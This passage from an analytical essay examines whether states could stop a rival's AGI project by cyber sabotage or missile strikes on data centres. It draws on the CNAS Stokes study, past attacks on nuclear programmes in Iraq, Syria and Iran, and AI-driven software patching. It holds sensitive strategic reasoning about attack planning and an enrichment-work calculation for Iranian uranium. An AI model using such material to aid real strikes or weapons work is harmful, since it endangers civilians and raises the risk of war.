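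The last two rows have the same chance of success. Better spying, hacking or targeting would not make the weaker state's missile strike worthwhile, because even if the strike were certain to succeed, the state would gain 100 units and lose 135. The stronger state gains more than it loses because its rival is less willing to retaliate. A rival decides how to respond by weighing what it would gain and lose in the next round, and an opponent with superior forces can make that round look hopeless.

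So a state may need only a small lead in the tools of disruption but a large lead in the arms that back them up. The lead in arms matters less at the bottom of the ladder, where the target often does nothing. At the top, even a large lead in conventional arms does not reduce the 1,000 units. That would require the ability to destroy or intercept the rival's nuclear weapons, which amounts to military dominance. Superior arms might also make war more likely if they led the rival to think it was about to lose its deterrent.

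Whether a strike looks worthwhile depends heavily on how dangerous the project seems. If leaders put the chance of disaster at 50%, a missile strike with a 60% chance of success averts an expected 300 units of harm and causes 135. It looks worthwhile even without military superiority, so a frightened government might attack from a weak position.

### What did CNAS propose?

Few think tanks have discussed such attacks in public. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (late August 2026) is by Jacob Stokes, who advised Joe Biden on national security when Biden was vice-president. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and follows the rivalry between the United States and China through four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it.

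Its executive summary is restrained and does not mention military strikes. Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might sometimes fail. He recommends that Washington rehearse a crisis in which China is close to AGI, to learn when and how Washington might intervene. He also wants Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

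The public learned of the study's ranking of risks mainly through press quotations. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, a state that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He ranks missiles and bombs as the most dangerous option and the most likely to cause escalation. *Съветник на Обама*, from the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, reports that he is optimistic about cyberattacks because states already partly accept them as normal conduct short of war. It also quotes his warning that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed.

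Stokes argues that governments should study the last item on that list in advance, but TechRadar's headline presents it as a recommendation to bomb. Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) represents his words more accurately. It explains that he is describing the options of a hypothetical "laggard state", and quotes him as saying that conventional munitions could destroy data centres. This is still a serious proposal, and *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that he includes preventive strikes before China has AGI.

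Dir.bg complains that the study does not consider how China would probably respond to bombing. Even the hostile Global Times reports, in *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, that Stokes acknowledges the danger of military escalation. But applying the condition for rational enforcement requires estimating that danger, which is harder than acknowledging it. William Hartung, an arms analyst quoted by 观察者网, called it extremely reckless to strike Chinese data centres over how China might use them in future.

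In Stokes's scenario, the attacker is behind in AI. The options Stokes describes need intelligence, hackers and missiles, which a state can have without the best models. He doubts that Washington has enough intelligence capability, because he says that for decades American intelligence has not been organised to steal technological secrets.

### What could turn a strike into a war?

A target is more likely to escalate if it can't tell what the attack was for. The great powers have no agreed red line for AI, and Stokes warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither sudden nor observable. After an attack on its data centre, a government might not know which of its projects had prompted the attack, or what it could stop doing to prevent another. It might reasonably conclude that the enforcer objected to its having any advanced AI.

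The building may also serve many other purposes. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that owners are refitting many conventional data centres to hold AI chips alongside ordinary processors. An attack on a training run could therefore cut off hospitals or banks that use the same site. Fortune (2026) quotes David Deptula, a retired American general, who argues that the United States will need data infrastructure to connect its long-range munitions, combat aircraft, space systems and missile defences. If China's armed forces come to rely on data centres in the same way, a strike meant to stop a training run could also leave their commanders unable to see whether more attacks were coming.

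An attack on a data centre far inland might make Chinese commanders suspect the start of a strike on their nuclear forces. The attacker would probably have to blind radars and suppress air defences, as it would before a strike on nuclear forces. The commanders also couldn't be sure what an incoming missile carried or where it would land. Huawei's Horinger site, for example, is in Inner Mongolia, a few hundred kilometres from one of China's new fields of missile silos. A cautious commander would disperse the mobile launchers and bring warheads out of storage, and American analysts might read this as preparation for a nuclear attack.

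Physical attacks are also more likely to look like the start of a wider conflict. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* points out that pipelines and water plants were always vulnerable to physical attack, but that historically such an attack could signal that a wider conflict was starting or escalating.

How much the target would risk depends on what it thinks it would lose. Delaney estimates that China would probably expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. However, the CNAS study finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's agenda but does not currently guide China's AI researchers as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. An early attack might therefore threaten less of what Beijing values, but it might also persuade Beijing that AGI matters more than it had thought.

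### What could keep the response limited?

Deniability works best when both governments want to avoid a war. Soviet pilots fought Americans over Korea from late 1950, in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. American leaders knew this and kept quiet, partly because an angry public might have demanded a wider war. A government that has lost a data centre to sabotage could likewise blame an electrical fire. This is harder if hundreds of employees know the real cause, and almost impossible after a missile strike.

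*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, like Delaney, recommends putting data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people and so create less pressure for revenge. But China also puts its missile silos in remote places, so moving data centres out of the cities could make an attack on them easier to mistake for an attack on the silos. The two governments would have to choose sites far from both cities and silos.

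Warning can save lives too. In January 2020, after an American drone killed one of its generals, Iran warned the Iraqi government and then fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. The missiles killed nobody, though more than 100 soldiers suffered brain injuries, and Trump chose not to strike back. An enforcer could similarly give a data centre's staff an hour to leave. They might use the hour to copy the model's weights, so the warning would lower the risk of war but make the attack less effective.

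The enforcer could also state a limited aim, such as stopping one training run, and say what the rival may continue to do. This promise would be more believable if the enforcer made it before the attack and accepted similar limits on its own projects. A leader that destroyed a rival's data centre and kept training its own models would struggle to convince anyone that its aim was limited. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 suggests that such promises may not hold for long in any case, though the ceasefire also shows that nuclear powers can stop after exchanging missiles.

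### Would the threat make rivals rush or hide?

A rival that expects an attack may change its behaviour long before one comes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger of an all-out race to the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A rival threatened with the bombing of its data centres would learn that the enforcer holds this belief. One reader of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* similarly worried that describing sabotage as inevitable while recommending it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The reaction to Stokes gives some support to this worry. 观察者网 said that a think tank's report was not government policy, but the Global Times suggested that such ideas could enter policy when the people who wrote them returned to government.

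RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting means sabotaging the other side. Growth is highest if both cooperate, and both are better off than if they sabotage each other. But each side does better by choosing sabotage whether or not the other does, so both choose it in the equilibrium of the single-round game.

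Repeating the game can change the result. Suppose each side gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur gets 5 and its victim 0. If one act of sabotage ends cooperation for good, standard theory says that cooperation can last when the chance of another round is at least

(5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 50%

Governments that expect a long rivalry have a strong reason for restraint. That reason disappears if they come to think that the next breakthrough will decide the rivalry, because they then see little chance of another round of competition.

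The threat of attack also gives a project a reason to rush. Suppose a project needs five more months of training and three months of safety tests, and faces a 5% chance of a crippling attack each month. It has a 66% chance of finishing (0.95⁸), or 77% (0.95⁵) if its leaders skip the tests. With a 20% monthly risk, skipping the tests nearly doubles the chance, from 17% to 33%. So unless the threat is strong enough to make the rival give up, strengthening it gives the rival more reason to skip the tests that an enforcer worried about loss of control would want it to run.

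Hiding, by contrast, slows a project down, because it has to stay small enough to escape satellites. In the earlier example, a site with 10,000 chips would need about four years, and by then the leader would have advanced further. That helps an enforcer worried about falling behind. But a secret project can't easily consult outside safety researchers, and its staff can't warn anyone abroad if their system starts to behave dangerously.

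## What does the use of force against nuclear programmes show?

Governments have tried to stop one another's nuclear programmes by force since the Second World War, and these attempts are the nearest thing to evidence about enforcing a ban on dangerous AI. In each of the six cases below, the enforcer had a large military advantage of some kind. The results ranged from no delay to the apparent end of the programme.

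| Case | Enforcer's military margin | What it knew | What it did | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and the Soviet bomb, 1945–49 | The only nuclear weapons in the world, but weaker armies in Europe | Very little | Tried to corner uranium, but never attacked the programme | Small at most | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | Overwhelming nuclear and air superiority | Where the main sites were, but not what each one made | Studied air strikes and commando raids, then decided against them | None | China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
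| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | A better air force, and probably nuclear weapons | Where the reactor was and how far building had got | Bombed the reactor | Disputed | No immediate retaliation, but a secret weapons programme |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | A better air force, and probably nuclear weapons | What the reactor looked like inside | Bombed the reactor | Apparently permanent | Syria denied it had a reactor and did not retaliate |
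| Stuxnet and Iran, to 2010 | Far stronger forces, and a cyber weapon Iran could not match | How the plant's control system worked | Wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges | Probably a year at most | Iran replaced the machines and probably hit back online |
| United States, Israel and Iran, 2025–26 | Command of the air | The declared plants and stocks before the attack, much less afterwards | Bombed the plants, then fought a longer war | Unknown | Missiles, drones, a closed strait and no access for inspectors |

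### A monopoly that Washington did not use

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, and it tried to prolong this monopoly by controlling uranium supplies. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, set out to buy up the world's known uranium ore. In March 1945 he had American bombers destroy a uranium plant at Oranienburg, near Berlin, before the Red Army reached it. But Soviet teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide elsewhere in Germany, which they estimated saved them about a year. The Soviet Union then opened mines in Central Asia and eastern Europe.

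Winter-Levy and Lalwani attribute American restraint to the public's unwillingness to tolerate a surprise attack, but this is only a partial explanation. The nuclear monopoly also gave the United States less military advantage than the term suggests. The country had nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, and it did not know where the important Soviet plants were. In 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40% but would not by itself make Moscow surrender or keep its army out of western Europe.

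So the United States had a monopoly on the decisive weapon without having military dominance. Denying the Soviet Union a bomb would have been no easier, because the United States did not know which few buildings mattered and would have had to attack the whole country. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the next month. It was a copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, built with the help of designs from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

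### The Chinese bomb, 1963–64

China was a far weaker target. American bombers and missiles could reach it, and it could not strike back at the United States. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct how seriously Washington considered an attack. President Kennedy thought out loud about sending an anonymous aircraft to destroy China's nuclear facilities, since there were only a couple. He was also willing to give up a planned NATO missile force if that would secure Soviet cooperation.

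Kennedy had reason to want Soviet help. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that an American attack on China might well bring retaliation and escalation, but they thought China might give way quickly if the Soviet Union cooperated. When Kennedy's envoy raised the subject in July, the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, played down the danger from China and would not discuss joint action.

American officials then considered acting without him. In December, the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional air strikes. The CIA and Taiwan's government discussed flying in Taiwanese commandos, though Kennedy doubted that 300 to 500 men could reach a site as remote as Baotou without being shot down.

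The planners misunderstood what they would be attacking. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for the reactor that would produce it. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Analysts had photographed that plant but judged that it had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages it needed. Lanzhou produced its first satisfactory weapons material in January 1964. A raid that destroyed only the Baotou plant would have left the source of the bomb's uranium intact.

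In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, completed a secret study of the options for action against China's nuclear programme. He thought an attack might delay it by four or five years. China would then probably rebuild underground behind stronger air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. No one could be sure that the target list was complete.

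Robert Johnson had argued in earlier papers that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power, because the United States would remain so much stronger. On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than have the United States attack alone and unprovoked, and the president agreed.

Three weeks earlier, the intelligence agencies had predicted that China would not test until after the end of the year, but it tested on 16 October. American scientists did not learn that the bomb contained uranium until they analysed the fallout.

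American superiority made an attack conceivable, but it also made the Chinese bomb seem bearable, which reduced the reason to attack. In December 1964, during a policy review that followed the test, the arms control official George Rathjens objected that Robert Johnson had underestimated the danger, because losing two or three of its biggest cities would hurt the United States far more than China. Burr and Richelson think restraint was wise, since China did not become more aggressive once it had the bomb. They also note that in August 1969, during fighting on the Sino-Soviet border, the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear facilities. China had nuclear weapons by then, and the Soviet Union did not attack, though it is not clear that Moscow meant the threat.

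### Did the Osirak strike slow Iraq or spur it on?

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel used 14 aircraft, eight of them carrying bombs, and lost none. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not retaliate at the time.

Defenders of the strike on Osirak point out that Iraq lost its most obvious source of plutonium, that France never rebuilt the reactor, and that Saddam Hussein still had no bomb when he invaded Kuwait nine years later. Sceptics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. Iraq also depended on foreign fuel, which its suppliers would probably have cut off if they had caught it cheating.

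The strongest evidence for the sceptics comes from Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on several new Iraqi sources. It finds that the attack on Osirak forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and funding. The article cites Scott Silverstone's "preventive war paradox", in which a successful attack leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

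Both sides may be right about part of this. An attack can increase the work a programme has left and also the effort its government puts in:

new time to a bomb = old time × increase in work ÷ increase in effective effort

Suppose Iraq had been ten years from a bomb and the strike quadrupled the remaining work. With ten times the staff and money, Iraq would have needed four years if the work went ten times as fast, or about 13 if waste and disorganisation meant it went only three times as fast. Nobody knows the true figures. How long Iraq would have taken without the strike is even harder to estimate, because on Braut-Hegghammer's account it had no weapons programme in 1981 to measure from. Saddam might have started one later anyway.

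The attack also left outsiders knowing much less about what Iraq was doing. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief, warns that strikes can drive a programme underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. UN inspectors later identified more than 20. The coalition controlled the air over Iraq throughout the war, but it could only bomb the sites it knew about.

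### A reactor in the Syrian desert

The clearest success, Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in September 2007, was also the one with the best intelligence. Earlier that year Israel had obtained photographs taken inside a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria, which showed a nearly finished reactor of North Korean design. President George W. Bush had declined to bomb it, partly because American intelligence agencies had found no plant for extracting the plutonium and so had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme.

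Israel then said nothing in public for more than ten years. President Assad could therefore deny that there had been a reactor, and he had less need to avenge it. Syria cleared away the wreckage and put up another building on the site. No evidence has emerged that it tried to build a replacement reactor, and a civil war began there in 2011. Syria had relied on foreign help and had apparently put all its effort into one building, so the case is weak evidence about what force would achieve against a large country with its own engineers and many sites.

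### The centrifuges at Natanz

Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is the main precedent for covert sabotage. It infected the computers controlling the uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz and changed the centrifuges' speed until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, but it still produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009.

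In a 2013 study of Stuxnet, the political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded that cyber weapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weaker ones, contrary to the popular view that they favour the weak. Building Stuxnet took years of preparation, detailed knowledge of one plant and resources that few states have. Lindsay also argued that such weapons are most attractive when deterrence is working, because an attacker that fears open war will look for a covert alternative.

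That second conclusion is encouraging for a state that wants to sabotage a nuclear-armed rival's training run without starting a war. But the delay was small, and Iran learned from the attack. The attackers' larger advantage in conventional arms did not make the worm more effective.

### Where is Iran's uranium?

By June 2025 Iran was operating three enrichment plants, and IAEA inspectors were visiting its sites almost daily. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Israel began bombing on 13 June, the United States joined later, and the campaign lasted 12 days. Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), a Reuters story, says the attacks are thought to have destroyed or badly damaged all three plants.

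Enriched uranium retains most of the work that went into making it, so losing the enrichment plants matters less than it seems. Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU). To get 25 kg of 90% uranium, roughly enough for a bomb, Iran could start with 43.75 kg at 60% and have 18.75 kg left over at 20%. The work needed is the total value of the output minus the total value of the input, where the value of a kilogram is V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*)) and *x* is the share of uranium-235.

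25 × V(0.90) + 18.75 × V(0.20) − 43.75 × V(0.60) ≈ 44 + 15.6 − 3.5 ≈ 56 SWU

Producing the same 25 kg from natural uranium would take about 4,800 SWU, so Iran had already done nearly 99% of the work. A hidden hall with 174 centrifuges, each doing 6 SWU a year, could do the rest in about three weeks, whereas starting from natural uranium would take it more than four and a half years.

Iran seems to have moved much of its highly enriched uranium underground before the strikes. IAEA satellite images show a lorry taking 18 blue containers into a tunnel at Isfahan on 9 June 2025, according to CafeF's *Kho uranium làm giàu cao của Iran ở đâu* (2026). The agency suspects that the containers held highly enriched uranium and estimates that more than 200 kg of uranium enriched to 60% may be in the tunnels, which appear to have survived. Some may also remain at Natanz, and the strikes may have destroyed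 some elsewhere.

Iran responded to the attack by suspending cooperation with the inspectors. It later let them into some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. By November 2025 the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", meaning it could no longer trace declared material from one inspection to the next (Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025)). By then, European governments had brought back UN sanctions. On 27 February 2026 the agency told its members that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance at Isfahan, and the next day the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

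This second war has been much larger. The opening strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran has fired missiles and drones at its neighbours, including the drones that hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, and has closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that experts thought the main nuclear sites were badly damaged but that Iran might still have enough 60% uranium for up to ten bombs. The figure was the same before the first strike in 2025. In October the American vice-president, JD Vance, was still demanding a "meaningful" cut in enrichment capacity as a condition for ending the war (Murphy 2026, *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*).

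The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 shows how little outsiders now know about Iran's nuclear material. The agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material from peaceful use, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). In September, its board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The agency has also lost track of about 8,600 kg of low-enriched uranium, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

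There may also be a fourth enrichment plant. Iran declared one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. On 18 November the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told reporters that it could not say where Iran's material was or what had happened to it.

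Iran refuses to discuss inspections while the United States threatens further attacks. Its foreign minister says that the uranium stockpile will not leave the country and that Iran's nuclear doctrine has not changed for now (JNS's *Iran's top diplomat sets 'red lines' on uranium stockpile*). But Iran has also raised the prospect of enriching to 90%, according to Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*.

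Iran has also kept building underground. On 26 November Asharq Al-Awsat reported that analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington, had identified a fortified site inside a mountain between Isfahan and Natanz. Construction began in December 2025 and continued through the war. The analysts think the site may be for missiles but cannot rule out a nuclear purpose.

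The attacks did deprive Iran of most of its known capacity to enrich uranium, and there is no public evidence that it has built a bomb. But the length of the delay depends on whether Iran can reach the uranium and has a working plant somewhere. The attackers have not established either, even though they could bomb almost anywhere in the country and had killed its leader. Inspectors might have told them, but lost their access because of the bombing. The fighting also continues. In mid-November, American aircraft were hitting missile sites while Bahrain and Kuwait dealt with drone attacks (JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026)).

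### What do the wider studies find?

Six cases are too few to generalise from, but Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tested statistically what made an attack more likely. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. Governments were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use a nuclear weapon or become more aggressive once it had one. The published version (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) gives three conditions that increase this fear: a history of violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government on the other side, and clashing foreign policies.

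The study covers only targets without nuclear weapons. Its finding about retaliation suggests that governments will accept missile attacks and terrorism to stop a bomb, but it doesn't show whether they would accept a risk of nuclear war. In 1963–64, when the target was China, a large country that could attack Taiwan and American bases, the possible response was a major consideration in Robert Johnson's advice.

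In a later study, the same two scholars examined each of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 to see whether it had worked. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the bombers missed or did not know where the important sites were.

They also found that the attacks that produced a delay came well before the target was close to a bomb, when there was least legal justification for them and other countries were most likely to object. An enforcer that waited for clear proof of danger could justify an attack more easily, but the attack would be less likely to work. This dilemma may be worse with AI, since a government that strikes before a training run starts would be attacking a data centre that has not yet been used.

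### Reading the record both ways

Osirak and al-Kibar are the strongest cases for the view that denial needs a smaller lead than dominance. Israel could not have conquered Iraq, but to strike Osirak it needed only a few good aircraft, accurate information and a fixed target. Stuxnet required even less force. These cases establish the limited claim that a state can damage a rival's programme without defeating the rival.

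But the attacks in the table all fell on countries that had weaker air forces than the attacker and no nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, calls attacks on nuclear programmes relatively rare, and governments presumably chose the cases that looked easiest. The United States held back from attacking the Soviet and Chinese programmes, even though neither country had the bomb yet. A known exception is Iraq, which fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona in February 1991, although Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. The missiles missed, and Israel, under American pressure, did not retaliate. This was a single failed attack by a state already losing a war, so it is weak evidence of what China would do.

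The amount of force an enforcer could use is also a poor predictor of how well it did. Israel had photographs from inside the Syrian reactor and ended the programme in one night. The United States and Israel have used far more force against Iran since February 2026, but they cannot say where the uranium is. Information about the target seems to have mattered more than a larger advantage in weapons, at least once the attacker had enough to get its aircraft there and back.

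Denial also took more force when it had to be repeated. Iran faced a computer worm, then 12 days of bombing, then a war that has lasted nine months so far. Iraq lost one reactor in 1981, much more in 1991, and its government in 2003, by which time it had no nuclear weapons programme left. In both countries, the state that made the first limited attack, or another state with the same aim, later fought the kind of war that denial is supposed to avoid. A nuclear-armed rival could prevent this escalation by threatening nuclear retaliation, which Iraq and Iran could not do, so an enforcer might be unable to go beyond the first, limited attacks.

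### How is an AI project a different kind of target?

Chips are easier to move than an enrichment plant. A plant consists of thousands of delicate machines joined by pipework under vacuum, and engineers have to rebuild and test all of it after a move. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so the 100,000 chips in the earlier example would weigh about 1,600 tonnes in their servers and fill about 80 lorries. A thousand chips would fit on one lorry. The owner still needs power and cooling at the new site, which limits where the chips can go.

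The greater difference is that a model can survive an attack more easily than enriched uranium, because a developer can keep copies of its weights in several countries at once. Iran's 60% uranium is like a saved copy of a half-trained model in that both preserve work after the machines that did it are gone. But uranium can't be copied. Moving Iran's took a lorry, which satellites saw, and an attacker can try to bury or seize it. A finished model is also easier to use once stolen, since the thief needs only the chips to run it, whereas Soviet engineers still had to build the factories after spies had spent years getting enough of the American bomb's design to Moscow.

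Nuclear work also leaves physical traces. Inspectors who visited al-Kibar in 2008 found uranium particles, although Syria had cleared the site. In 1964 American aircraft collected debris from the Chinese test on more than 30 flights, and within days scientists knew what kind of bomb China had tested. A forbidden training run leaves no such traces, and its success produces no detectable event like a nuclear explosion. After an attack, the enforcer would have even less evidence of what the rival still had than the IAEA has in Iran.

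Uranium enriched to 60% has no credible peaceful purpose, which makes it easier to persuade other governments that something is wrong. Most advanced AI chips, by contrast, do ordinary commercial work, so a campaign wide enough to find and remove every possible site would damage a country's economy far more than losing its enrichment plants damaged Iran's.

Some features of AI favour the enforcer. Osirak stayed in ruins partly because France did not replace it, and a country that depends on foreign chips might likewise be unable to replace those it loses. Groves failed to gain control of the world's uranium because the ore turned out to be common, whereas only a few companies can make the best chips. Enriched uranium will be just as useful in 20 years, but a model soon falls behind the leader's, though it may still be dangerous.

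However, an enforcer would have little time to decide whether to attack. The training run in the earlier example would be over in 145 days, while the United States took more than three years to decide against attacking the Chinese nuclear programme. Kennedy first raised the programme with Khrushchev in June 1961, and the decision came in September 1964. In that time the United States launched dozens of spy satellites, consulted Moscow and Taiwan, and commissioned several studies, but still misidentified the main plant.

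## Could better defences make it unnecessary to stop rivals?

A leader that could withstand whatever a rival's AI might do could let the rival's training run finish, instead of having to decide within the run's 145 days whether to attack a data centre. It could then use its own, better AI to limit the effects, much as Karnofsky's imaginary company deploys safe systems to reduce the danger from everyone else's. The rival would have far less reason to retaliate, because it would keep its data centres and its missiles.

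*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems developers build and who can use them, as most policy tries to do, becomes harder as training gets cheaper. It recommends that governments also reduce the harm a system can do once people have it, which it calls adaptation. To protect against a cyberattack on a power grid, for example, a government can catch intruders early and use AI to repair the grid's software. It can also give hospitals backup generators in case the attack succeeds, which requires no lead in AI.

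The attackers in that example are terrorists, and a rival state would have more skill and patience. But one of the paper's suggestions depends on a lead. Because the best models are ahead of those most people can use, defenders with early access might repair software faster than attackers could exploit it. Bernardi and colleagues cite Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who argued in 2023 for speeding up technologies that favour the defender, an approach his supporters call defensive acceleration.

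With the lead measured in months of model capability, a defence arrives in time if

lead + time the rival needs to prepare an attack ≥ time to develop the defence + time to deploy it

Suppose the lead is seven months, the rival needs one more month to prepare, and a defence takes a year to develop and deploy. The rival then has 12 − 8 = 4 months to use each weakness that AI learns to exploit. The gap reopens with each new generation of models, so the leader can't close it permanently with one round of defences.

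| Threat | Main defences | What takes longest | Is a lead of months enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Repair flaws, expose fewer machines, keep backups | Getting repairs written and installed | For well-run networks, but not for old or neglected equipment |
| Engineered pathogen | Early detection, masks, cleaner air, vaccines | Manufacturing, and fitting out buildings | Only if most of the work is done beforehand |
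| New weapons | Interceptors, jamming, shelters, dispersal | Building factories and training troops | Sometimes, because the rival has to build factories too |
| AI beyond anyone's control | Containment, monitoring, a stronger AI that people do control | Learning how to control such systems | Nobody knows |

### What happened when defenders went first?

The best evidence is about software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement, warned that defending the world's computers "might take years", while AI would advance substantially within months. In June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations. It thought models with similar hacking skills could become more common within six to 12 months, according to VPN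 Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*.

Anthropic and its partners found flaws quickly. After a month, they had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds by July, based on a survey of only some partners.

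Repairs have been much slower.

| Programme and date | Flaws | Repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's serious open-source reports, May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| All Anthropic's open-source reports, November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Anthropic and its partners, October | Over 135,000 | Over 9,300 | 7% or more |
| OpenAI's Patch the Planet, October | 1,995 | 466 | 23% |

Much of the internet runs on open-source software, which anyone may use and change, and its maintainers are often volunteers. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 possible flaws, but people had independently reviewed only 6,376, most of which were real. If all 629 repairs date from the seven months since the April launch, maintainers were fixing about 90 flaws a month, and at that pace the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take about four years. The pace may well rise, because many of the reports are recent,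 but some maintainers had asked the company in the spring to send reports more slowly.

The October total, from Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026), probably understates the repairs, because fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had fixed, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Companies that own their code can fix flaws faster than volunteers. Mozilla repaired 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, and businesses using a publicly available Claude model fixed more than 2,100 in three weeks.

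*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a harsher count. It found only 217 repairs marked in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 of them since early September, while the list of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000. Comparing the 217 repairs with the whole list makes the programme look worse than it is, because maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has reported to them. But the quality of the reports is also in doubt, since maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

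VulnCheck also knows of attackers using only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This is mildly reassuring about criminals, but it is much weaker evidence about a hostile state, which might save a good flaw for a crisis and so not show up in such a count until then.

AI may also speed up repairs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes agents that trace a flaw through the code and propose a repair for engineers to review. In Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, the partners had written 679 repairs by late October and maintainers had accepted 466, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 accepted changes and found that they had introduced 21 new faults. None of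 these weakened security, but a power station's operator still has good reason to test a repair before installing it, because a new fault could stop the station's software from working.

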